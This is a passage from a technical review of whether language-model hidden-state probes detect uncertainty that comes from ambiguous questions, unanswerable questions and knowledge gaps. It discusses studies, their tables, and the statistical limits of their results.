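| Easy questions, model after unlearning | 10 of 12 | 0.35 | 2 of 12 |
| Ambiguity labels | 8 of 12 | 0.37 | 0 of 12 |

Eight of the twelve cases show an improvement, but every ambiguity probe still does worse than a detector that always reports 0.5, which scores 0.25. The best probe, for Gemma on GPQA before the answer, scores 0.257.

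Hager and colleagues conclude that separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions and separating confident from unconfident answers are "too dissimilar to generalize". Their main evidence is that AUROC often fell sharply. For Llama, measured after the answer, it dropped from 0.685 to 0.435 on GPQA and from 0.741 to 0.559 on MMLU-Pro.

In the first version of the paper, dated 14 May 2026, the text reports that AUROC fell below chance in three settings, but the table shows only two, at 0.435 and 0.451. The ARC-Easy results may also contain a copying error, because Phi-4's unlearning probes have identical scores before and after the answer on all three measures. Neither problem affects the main comparison much.

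### How lower confidence improves the Brier score

Most of the improvement in Brier scores comes from lower confidence. Suppose a detector gives every answer the same confidence $c$, and the model's accuracy is $a$. The detector's Brier score is then

$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Moving $c$ closer to $a$ reduces the first term, while the second depends only on the test.

This explains the results for Llama on GPQA before the answer almost completely. Llama's accuracy was 0.247. If a probe is too confident throughout, its average confidence is this accuracy plus its ECE. The table uses that assumption to calculate what a detector with the same average confidence, but no ability to tell questions apart, would score:

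| Probe | Average confidence (calculated) | Brier score if every question got that confidence (calculated) | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.98 | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Ambiguity | 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.469 |
| Unlearning | 0.79 | 0.484 | 0.490 |
| Dropout | 0.52 | 0.262 | 0.267 |

All four probes do slightly worse than the imaginary detectors. Dropout cuts the Brier score by more than half because it lowers the probe's average confidence from 98 percent to about 52 percent. Ambiguity training also lowers both, but by less.

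All four of the ambiguity probes' failures were on Phi-4, the most accurate of the three models on both tests. Phi-4's base probes were less overconfident than the other models', so there was less to gain from lowering their confidence. On GPQA before the answer, ambiguity training increased the calibration error for Phi-4 from 0.250 to 0.429.

A stricter baseline is to predict the model's overall test accuracy, $a$, for every question. This gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, and only 3 of the study's 48 results on the hard tests are better. All three come from damaged-model probes reading after the answer on MMLU-Pro. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the accuracy on new questions in advance, but it shows how little the probes add beyond the average accuracy.

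Lower confidence can also hurt calibration on easy questions. Phi-4 got 97.9 percent of ARC-Easy right, but its before-answer dropout probe had a calibration error of 0.267. If the probe was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 71 percent. Unlearning did less harm on easy questions and often slightly improved the Brier score.

Hager and colleagues also looked at model size, using only MMLU-Pro questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. The base probes' Brier scores were worse for larger models, while the damaged-model probes' scores stayed fairly stable. But the three models come from three companies and differ in much more than size, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

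### What happened to the ranking

Uniformly lower confidence doesn't affect AUROC. These are the AUROC scores for all twelve settings:

| Test and model | Position | Base | Dropout | Unlearning | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama | Before | 0.550 | 0.592 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | Before | 0.502 | 0.571 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| GPQA, Gemma | Before | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.558 |
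| MMLU-Pro, Llama | Before | 0.558 | 0.563 | 0.534 | 0.598 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | Before | 0.636 | 0.542 | 0.621 | 0.558 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | Before | 0.467 | 0.492 | 0.554 | 0.451 |
| GPQA, Llama | After | 0.685 | 0.624 | 0.532 | 0.435 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | After | 0.591 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.510 |
| GPQA, Gemma | After | 0.486 | 0.529 | 0.417 | 0.549 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | After | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.631 | 0.559 |
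| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | After | 0.683 | 0.655 | 0.719 | 0.576 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | After | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.684 |

Counting improvements can be misleading here too. Ambiguity training raised AUROC in five settings, unlearning in four. The difference between the methods is in the size of the changes, and it appears only after the answer. The averages below are arithmetic from the same results:

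| Position | Base AUROC | Change with dropout | Change with unlearning | Change with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.53 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| After the answer | 0.65 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Before the answer, the base probes rank barely better than guessing, so a probe trained on ambiguous questions could score about as well without having learned anything useful. These six settings therefore provide little evidence about whether the signal transfers. The scores are probably poor because the model hasn't reasoned about the question yet, and its hidden state at that point may contain little information about whether a later calculation will go wrong.

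After the answer, the base probes have an average AUROC of 0.65, and ambiguity training removes about two thirds of their advantage over guessing. The loss averages 0.22 for Llama and 0.09 for Phi-4, while Gemma gains 0.01. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma's ambiguity probe scored 0.684, about the same as the dropout and unlearning probes. The evidence that ambiguity training destroys ranking in general therefore comes largely from Llama.

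### How much of this could be chance

GPQA Diamond is a small test, so its AUROC scores are imprecise. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the uncertainty. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung disease, uses it to check whether a sample of patients is large enough:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

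$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Llama got about 49 GPQA questions right and 149 wrong, which gives a standard error of about 0.048 at an AUROC of 0.5 (chance). The lung study, with groups of similar size (41 and 152 patients), has a standard error of 0.047 at an expected AUROC of 0.75.

Llama's ambiguity score of 0.435 is only 1.4 standard errors below 0.5, so it isn't good evidence that the probe ranks answers worse than guessing would. The drop from 0.685 is much harder to explain as noise. For two detectors tested on the same questions, the variance of the difference is

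$$V(A_1 - A_2) = V(A_1) + V(A_2) - 2\,C(A_1, A_2)$$

as *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same sample of questions tends to flatter both detectors. Hager and colleagues don't report it. If it is zero, the standard error of the difference is about 0.065, and the drop of 0.25 is nearly four times as large.

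MMLU-Pro scores are more precise. All three models got the same 780 questions right, and Llama's overall accuracy was 36.6 percent, so the test must contain at least 2,100 questions. The standard error at chance is therefore about 0.013 or less, far below Llama's drop of 0.18. These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Retraining the probe could also change the result, but the tables contain only one figure per setting and no measure of that variation.

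Another weakness of GPQA is that models can guess the right answer. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25 percent right, and Llama got 24.7 percent. If a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random, even a perfect detector of knowledge gaps couldn't tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. The best possible AUROC on GPQA would then be about 0.86 for Phi-4, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.50 for Llama.

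Llama's base probe scored 0.685 after the answer, well above that limit, so the assumption must be wrong for Llama or the probe must detect something other than knowledge. For example, it might detect formatting errors at the end of the response. Hager and colleagues extract the final answer from a standard pair of tags, so a response that misused them would presumably count as wrong. Either way, the largest drop in the study comes from a test on which it is unclear what the base probe had learned. Llama's drop on MMLU-Pro is better evidence, because guessing among ten options would get only about 10 percent right.

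### Other explanations for the drop

The ambiguity probe differs from the base probe in several ways at once. AmbigNQ consists of open-ended questions that people typed into Google, many of them about sport, television or history. The hard tests are multiple-choice science and maths exams that often require calculation. The base, dropout and unlearning probes learned from easy question sets much closer to these tests.

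Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that even probes trained on correctness lose much of their ranking ability when they move between open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The change of format might therefore have caused the drop here, even if ambiguity and missing knowledge do share a signal. The test lacks a control probe trained on whether the model answers AmbigNQ questions correctly. If that probe ranked GPQA answers just as poorly, the change of format would be the more likely cause.

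The labels also changed, from whether the model's answer was right to whether annotators found the question ambiguous. As with the Clay Matthews question, a model may be confident in its answer to an "ambiguous" question, and the probe then learns to associate a fairly confident state with low confidence. Like the answerable half of SelfAware, the unambiguous half of the data must include some questions that an 8-billion-parameter model can't answer, and the probe learns to treat those knowledge gaps as examples of high confidence.

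This makes the experiment a poor test of whether two kinds of uncertainty share an internal signal. If the model isn't more uncertain about the ambiguous questions than about the others, the probe has no uncertainty signal to learn. It will learn whatever else separates the two groups, such as vague wording or a missing date. Failure on GPQA would then show only that vague wording doesn't predict wrong answers in physics.

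Llama's hidden states do contain information about ambiguity. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on one of Llama's middle layers that identified ambiguous questions from the same dataset with 91 percent accuracy. Their task was probably easier, because the clear questions were more specific rewrites of the ambiguous ones. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became a question about the NBA All-Star game. They also averaged the hidden states over the whole question, which gives a probe access to all of its wording.

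In that study, the signal was already near full strength before the fifth layer. This is consistent with the probe responding to missing details in the wording, but doesn't prove that it does. Hager and colleagues don't report how well their own ambiguity probes worked on AmbigNQ. If those probes had trouble recognising ambiguity, their failure on hard questions would be weak evidence about transfer.

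The damaged models are also an imperfect comparison, because dropout and unlearning may leave marks in the hidden states that ordinary ignorance doesn't. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers asked models whether someone had disturbed their internal processing. Undisturbed models answered "yes" at most 12.6 percent of the time. Under the strongest dropout, most models answered "yes" at least 66 percent of the time, although Llama-3.1-8B was among those that did so less often.

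*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found traces of Negative Preference Optimization and Representation Misdirection Unlearning in hidden states, even on questions unrelated to what the model had unlearned. A probe might learn to use these traces, which would be of little help on an undamaged model because they are absent there. This would tend to make artificial uncertainty look worse than it is.

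Models also differ in how well they withstand dropout. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) reports that this depends on a model's architecture and is unrelated to its size. The same dropout rate may therefore make one model slightly uncertain and cause another to produce nonsense, so it is hard to match artificial uncertainty across models.

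More importantly for the comparison, the damaged-model probes kept the base probe's labels and learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wrong answers may show the same signs in a lightly damaged model as in an undamaged one, so it isn't surprising that dropout preserves most of the ranking. The gap between dropout and ambiguity can't isolate the effect of epistemic as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, because the ambiguity probe also used different questions and a different task.

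### How far the result goes

These confounds matter less to someone building a detector. Whatever the cause, a probe trained on ambiguous questions was a poor replacement for one trained on the model's own right and wrong answers, and it lost ranking ability in five of the six settings after the answer.

The evidence for a shared signal is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six ambiguity probes ranked answers better than chance by more than four standard errors, so something they learned carries over, but it may not be uncertainty. For example, a probe that gives lower confidence to long or vaguely worded questions could rank answers above chance if the models also get more of those questions wrong.

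The sixth probe, for Gemma before the answer, scored 0.451, nearly four standard errors below chance. A signal that meant "no reliable answer here" in both cases should not reverse the ranking. Wording or subject matter could reverse it if the features that made a Google query look ambiguous happened to be more common in the exam questions Gemma got right.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the idea, that ambiguity and missing knowledge change the hidden state so similarly that almost any probe trained on one will detect the other. It is much weaker evidence against a partly shared signal, because the ambiguity labels may not have matched the model's uncertainty. The experiment also didn't test questions that no one can answer, such as the coin flip. These might make a model more uncertain than a question with two well-known answers, and a probe trained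 on them could behave quite differently.

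## Probes trained on unanswerable questions

Most research on probes for unanswerable questions uses questions about a supplied passage, like the SQuAD 2.0 question about a treaty that the passage never names. Models often invent an answer to such questions. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the models' hidden states still show that the answer is missing.

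They tested three models: Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (Google queries paired with Wikipedia paragraphs) and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. In the last two datasets, they made questions unanswerable by replacing a paragraph that contained the answer with a similar one that didn't. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the answer, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

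Their score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of "unanswerable" verdicts that are right, with recall $R$, the share of unanswerable questions found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The models' own behaviour was scored by treating any attempt at an answer as classifying the question as answerable. The ranges below cover the three models, with F1 multiplied by 100. The last row is calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

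| Verdict comes from | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, plain prompt | 37.3–46.3 | 5.7–21.8 | 6.8–17.1 |
| The model's answer, prompt that mentions unanswerable questions | 85.4–92.3 | 83.9–85.6 | 54.1–74.7 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 82.8–90.4 | 85.5–87.3 | 75.5–78.3 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With a plain prompt, the models rarely declined to answer, but the probes detected most of the unanswerable questions. The Natural Questions result is weaker evidence, because 69 percent of its test questions are unanswerable and a detector that flags every question scores 81.6. On the other two datasets, the probes beat flagging every question by 16 to 24 points.

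The second row of the table shows that the models' own answers did about as well as the probes on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions once the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, so this information may not be very hidden.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They applied an erasure method by Belrose and colleagues to Flan-UL2, which changes the hidden states as little as possible while making the two groups' averages equal:

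$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|Ph - h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Ph \mid y=1] = \mathbb{E}[Ph \mid y=0]$$

Here $P$ is the erasure matrix, and $y$ indicates whether the question is unanswerable. Once the two groups have equal averages, no linear probe can separate them better than a constant guess. On SQuAD 2.0, erasure cut the F1 of Flan-UL2's own verdicts from 50.1 to 31.2. It also reduced exact matches on answerable questions from 87.1 to 82.0 percent, so it did some general damage, but it affected abstention much more.

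The erasure experiment is evidence that the erased information affects abstention. However, the information was erased from the last layer, just before the model converts the hidden state into a word, where a representation of "this question is unanswerable" is hard to distinguish from a tendency to produce the word "unanswerable". The experiment also can't show whether the model uses the same information when it has a knowledge gap, because every question came with a passage.

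### How far the signal carries

Slobodkin and colleagues found that their probes also worked on the other two datasets, less well but far better than probes on the first layer. That comparison is weak, because the first-layer probes scored below the rule that flags every question. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so the probe couldn't pick up a refusal in the answer.

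Their datasets cover maths problems with a missing quantity, passages without the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. SUM and UMWP are the two maths sets. The ranges below cover all six models:

| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, averaged over datasets | 0.94–0.98 |
| One maths set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue, or the reverse | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths to SQuAD 2.0, or the reverse | 0.38–0.94 |
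| Maths to MuSiQue, or the reverse | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transfer well when the same kind of information is missing. Transfer between maths questions and questions about passages depends on the model and the layer. The maths and SQuAD 2.0 probes scored at least 0.66 at the layer that worked best for four of the datasets, but some scores fell as low as 0.38 when the layer was chosen using two more datasets as well.

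An AUROC of 0.17 fits a shared signal even less well than the 0.451 of Gemma's ambiguity probe, because the probe separates the two groups fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order.

Probes trained on single questions also did poorly when a problem was spread over several messages. Kamiński and colleagues built conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, for example by giving the number of muffin trays in one message and the price per muffin in another. The probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested, although the question was still whether the model had enough information. They classified the information as sufficient too early in 74 to 98 percent of conversations. A change of format can therefore prevent a probe from transferring even when the questions are unanswerable for the same reason, which makes the failure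 of ambiguity probes on exam questions harder to interpret.

Setting the threshold is another problem. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on other datasets to decide when four of the models should abstain. In the two models they examined more closely, the probes flagged 94 to 99 percent of maths problems and no SQuAD 2.0 questions, even though they usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance. A one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when necessary worked better than the probe in all four models.

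Using a different method to find the direction may improve transfer a little. Lavi and colleagues' mean-difference direction does slightly worse than a trained classifier on its own dataset but better on average on three of their evaluation datasets.

### Breaking the hidden state into features

A linear probe combines all the numbers in a hidden state, so it can mix general signs of unanswerability with quirks of its training data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether smaller building blocks transfer better. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state $h$ as a long list of numbers $z$ and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from it:

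$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned during training, and $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while leaving most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*, which researchers hope corresponds to a recognisable concept. The autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 have about 131,000 features per layer.

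Heindrich and colleagues used 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions to find the features that best predicted answerability. They compared these features with linear probes on the *residual stream*, the hidden state that passes from one layer to the next. They then tested both on other datasets:

| Test set | Questions | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,800 | The passage lacks the answer |
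| IDK | 484 | A short passage lacks the answer, such as the place of an arrest |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with the passage for a similar question |
| Equation | 2,000 | The last equation contains a variable without a value |
| Celebrity | 600 | The prompt asks for the age of an "actor" with a randomly generated name |

On SQuAD 2.0, the best single features reached about 0.8 accuracy, compared with about 0.9 for the linear probes. On the other datasets, neither method was consistently better. According to the conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, feature transfer ranged from almost random to better than the residual-stream probes. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 but didn't beat the best single feature elsewhere.

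The celebrity set is the closest of these to a knowledge gap, because the prompt contains no information about anyone's age. The model has to recall something about Gerard Butler, a real actor, and should find nothing about "Tania Scott", an invented one. The set differs slightly from the question about Ye Rongguang, because Ye has a birthplace the model could have learned, while Tania Scott has no age to learn. The labels also record fame rather than whether Gemma 2 knew the answer.

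At layer 31, the linear probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 did badly on celebrities, but a few features selected on the same dataset worked considerably better. At layer 20, both methods did worse on celebrities than on any other set. Gemma 2 had features at that layer that separated real actors from invented ones with over 80 percent accuracy, but the search on SQuAD 2.0 hadn't found them.

This fits the idea that an answer missing from the passage and knowledge missing from the model produce different signals. The evidence isn't strong, because the SQuAD 2.0 features also did badly on BoolQ, where the passage also lacks the answer. The linear probes were also unstable. Those trained on different samples of SQuAD 2.0 pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely.

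### Measuring what a passage adds

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, measured unanswerability without training a probe. Their score compares how predictable the words of a question $Q$ are with and without its passage $C$:

$$I_\ell(C \to Q) = H_\ell(Q \mid \varnothing) - H_\ell(Q \mid C)$$

To calculate $H_\ell$, they convert the hidden states at layer $\ell$ into next-token probabilities and average the number of bits needed for each token of the question. The score rises if the passage makes the question more predictable. They add up the scores from all layers and treat a low total as a sign that the question is unanswerable.

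Kim and colleagues report that this works better than semantic entropy and several other scores on three passage-based datasets. The "ambiguous prompts" in their title are prompts with vague or missing instructions, not ambiguous questions like the one about the capital of Georgia, so the study doesn't show whether ambiguity and unanswerability share a signal.

The score also depends heavily on those instructions. On QuAC, a set of conversational questions about passages, it was between −4 and −5 without an instruction. With the instruction "Is this question answerable?", it averaged 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. Other instructions separated the two groups better, with gaps of up to 0.184, but these averages come from only 100 examples.

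A comparison with Slobodkin-style probes is hard to interpret. Without an instruction, the layerwise score classified 74.8 percent of SQuAD 2.0 questions correctly, against 51.8 percent for a last-layer probe and 26.1 percent for a first-layer probe. Reversing the first-layer probe's yes/no verdicts would make it right 73.9 percent of the time, so either it had useful information with the wrong sign or there was a problem with its setup. On Natural Questions, the layerwise score and the last-layer probe were nearly equal, at 55.9 and 55.2 percent.

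The original method can't detect a knowledge gap. A question about Ye Rongguang's birthplace comes with no passage, so the formula's two terms are equal and the score is zero whether or not the model knows the answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) adapts the formula to measure how much a question makes the model's sampled answer more predictable. This version can be calculated for questions about both birthplaces and coin flips.

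### When wording gives the answer away

The wording of a question is a more serious problem when there is no passage. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" doesn't resemble a trivia question, and a detector can learn to separate the two kinds by their wording, without any information about the model's uncertainty.

Kamiński and colleagues tested how well a question's words alone reveal that it is unanswerable. Their classifier uses only which words a question contains, giving more weight to rare ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, a second collection of questions about the future, unsolved problems and similar matters. When trained on one collection and tested on the other, it still scored between 0.89 and 0.91. A probe that transfers between two such datasets may therefore be detecting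 only a shared style.

Passage-based datasets largely avoid this problem. In Kamiński and colleagues' version of MuSiQue, every question appears once with a sufficient passage and once with an insufficient one. The word classifier scored 0.48 on this set, about the same as guessing. Across the maths and passage-based sets, it scored 0.44 to 0.72 lower than the probes. The probes must therefore detect something beyond typical question wording, such as whether the passage and question fit together. A model could represent that relationship the way it represents grammar, without any general state of uncertainty.

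To remove the effect of wording on SelfAware, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the words in the question and subtracted the prediction. Probes on what remained still scored between 0.81 and 0.92, so wording doesn't explain the whole signal. Transfer from SelfAware to the maths problems in SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three models but stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 in the others, so differences in wording had hidden a partly shared signal in at least some models.

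Kamiński and colleagues conclude that it is still unresolved whether models have a separate representation for questions that nobody can answer. They call these questions "epistemic", although most involve something closer to aleatoric uncertainty as defined in the first section. Like SelfAware, their comparison also counts questions as answerable even when the model doesn't know the answer.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, make a related objection to SelfAware. They argue that its labels ignore what the model knows, so recognising an unanswerable question is reading comprehension rather than awareness of one's own knowledge.

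### What happens to the questions a model declines

An informal experiment in 2026 recorded how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to each SelfAware question. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). Accuracy reached this level by about layer 15. The model abstained on only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions.

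Llama also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4 percent, so it was slightly more likely to decline an answerable question than an unanswerable one. Some of those 641 questions probably fall in gaps in Llama's knowledge, so its hidden states on them offer an indirect test of whether knowledge gaps resemble unanswerable questions.

The experiment calculated the difference between the average hidden states of answerable and unanswerable questions at layer 15, then measured where each question lay along that direction. Positive values are on the answerable side:

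| Type of question and Llama's response | Questions | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, abstained | 641 | +1.56 | 0.94 |
| Answerable, answered | 1,696 | +1.43 | 1.11 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 252 | −1.47 | 1.24 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 780 | −1.82 | 1.05 |

The answerable questions that Llama declined lie slightly further from the unanswerable ones than those it answered. If the direction registered knowledge gaps, they should lie closer. If just one in ten of the declined questions looked like a typical unanswerable question and the rest looked like the questions Llama answered, their average would be about +1.11, well below the observed +1.56.

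Among the unanswerable questions, too, those that Llama declined are closer to the answerable side than those it answered. Slobodkin and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with passages, where the unanswerable questions that a model answered lay between the answerable questions and the ones it declined. A higher value along this direction doesn't seem to be what leads Llama to abstain on SelfAware.

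The probe's accuracy supports the same conclusion without relying on abstentions. At 97.4 percent balanced accuracy, it can have misclassified at most about 120 of the 2,337 answerable questions as unanswerable. If Llama did no better than GPT-4's 43 percent, it would miss more than 1,300 of them, and the probe would label over 1,200 of those "answerable". Even if some of the questions are defective, the probe probably does not detect most knowledge gaps.

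The table still doesn't compare known facts with unknown ones, because Llama's answers weren't checked for correctness. The 1,696 questions it answered must include many that it got wrong. Llama might also have declined a question because it was missing context, even though it knew the relevant fact, so an abstention isn't proof of a knowledge gap.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention. The experimenter checked 15 of these judgements and agreed with all of them, but a judge with an error rate of 18 percent would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty. The experiment also tested only one model.

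The biggest doubt is what the direction represents. Llama's probe had no control for wording, and wording alone separates SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions well. If the direction mainly distinguishes trivia questions from philosophical or personal ones, it will classify trivia questions as answerable whether or not Llama knows the answers. The result would then show that this direction misses knowledge gaps, but Llama could still have a shared uncertainty signal elsewhere in its hidden state.

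## Probes trained on what the model does not know

The SelfAware probe may have sorted questions by type rather than by what Llama knew. A more direct approach is to train a probe on knowledge gaps, using clear questions that the model answers wrongly. Such probes also test whether different knowledge gaps share a signal. If not knowing a birthplace produces a different signal from not knowing a chemistry fact, then there is no single knowledge-gap signal that unanswerable questions could also produce.

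### What the first probes learned to predict

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to predict how likely they were to answer a question correctly, a probability they called P(IK), for "I know". Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues report in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) that these predictions stayed accurate on new kinds of questions and tended to rise when the prompt contained relevant hints. They also note that every question in the 2022 study had one known answer, so the uncertainty was effectively always epistemic.

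Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. Chen and colleagues cite them as a sign that hidden states encode the spread of a model's answers before it has produced any output. The training labels need no answer key, because researchers only compare the sampled answers with one another. But spread can come from either kind of uncertainty, so the labels mix the two:

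| Question | Label for P(IK) | Label for a semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Ye Rongguang, with the model guessing between cities | Mostly wrong | High |
| Capital of Georgia, with the answers split between Tbilisi and Atlanta | Right, if the answer key accepts both | High |
| Result of a coin flip, with the model guessing | None, because there is no answer key | High |

Even if a semantic entropy probe flags all three questions, they may not share a signal. Suppose knowledge gaps shift the hidden state along a direction $a$ and coin flips shift it along a perpendicular direction $b$. A probe trained on both can learn the weights $w = a + b$ and respond to each, even though they share no signal. A transfer test, which trains the probe on one kind of question and tests it on the other, is more informative.

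### Sixteen datasets, sixteen directions

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, ran this kind of test using only questions that have correct answers. They used 16 datasets and nine models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every layer of every model, they trained one logistic-regression probe per dataset to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They then compared the probes' weights and tested each probe on the other datasets.

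The probes worked moderately well on their own datasets. The table shows average accuracy by kind of question for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The second has had *instruction tuning*, further training on written instructions and good responses to them.

| Kind of question | Datasets | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Lists of facts | 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
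| Common sense | 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| School science | 2 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Maths word problems | 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Writing code | 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

These figures use the best of 32 layers for each dataset. Cohen and colleagues describe only a training and a test split, so they probably picked that layer by its test score. If so, the figures are a little too high, because the best layer's score is partly due to luck.

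At layer 22 of the base model, nearly all pairs of probes had a cosine similarity close to zero, meaning their directions had little in common. At layer 26, most probes did well on their own dataset but close to chance on the others, and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues conclude that language models learn several largely independent kinds of uncertainty, and they suggest that this may contribute to false answers.

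Probes transferred well among the three maths datasets and among the fact-lookup datasets, sometimes matching the probe trained on the target dataset itself. These two exceptions matter more here than the general pattern because only some of the 16 datasets measure knowledge gaps in the ordinary sense. A model that fails a word problem may know every fact in it but be unable to do the calculation, and a model that writes faulty code may know the programming language well. The transfer among fact-lookup datasets suggests that missing facts produce a partly shared signal, and the lack of transfer between maths and trivia doesn't show otherwise.

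Instruction tuning also improved transfer between datasets, and the best layers came earlier in the network. That is encouraging for detectors, because most people use instruction-tuned models. There is weaker evidence that instruction tuning makes uncertainty easier to read in general. Llama's average best-layer accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.73, but most of the gain came from maths, and accuracy on fact lookup barely changed. Qwen3-14B's average stayed at 0.72. Teaching Mistral to use a special "I don't know" token, a different method, lowered its average from 0.69 to 0.67. Cohen and colleagues report improvements for all three models, but they compare averages layer by layer, while the figures here are for the best layer on each dataset.

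### Why perpendicular probes can share a signal

A cosine near zero looks like strong evidence for separate signals. However, a probe's weights depend on the background variation in its training data as well as on the signal. If two groups of hidden states have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together, and both groups follow bell curves, the best linear probe has weights

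$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. In two datasets, A and B, a knowledge gap raises the first number by one standard deviation and leaves the second unchanged, so the uncertainty signal is identical. The datasets differ only in how the two numbers normally correlate, which is 0.9 in A and −0.9 in B. To cancel this background variation, the best probe for A subtracts a multiple of the second number, while the best probe for B adds it. Their weights are $(1, -0.9)$ and $(1, 0.9)$, and the cosine between them is only 0.10.

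| Direction | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe for A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Best probe for B | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Difference between the group averages | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Both the low cosine and most of the loss in transfer come from variation unrelated to uncertainty. The difference between the averages does worse than a trained classifier on the dataset it was computed from, but it works equally well on both datasets. This may be why Lavi and colleagues found that such directions transferred somewhat better than trained classifiers.

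Small training sets also push cosines towards zero. Suppose that two researchers estimate the same direction from separate samples, each by taking the difference between the averages of $n$ right and $n$ wrong answers. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers with independent noise, and the true averages lie $s$ standard deviations apart, the expected cosine is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 2d/n}$$

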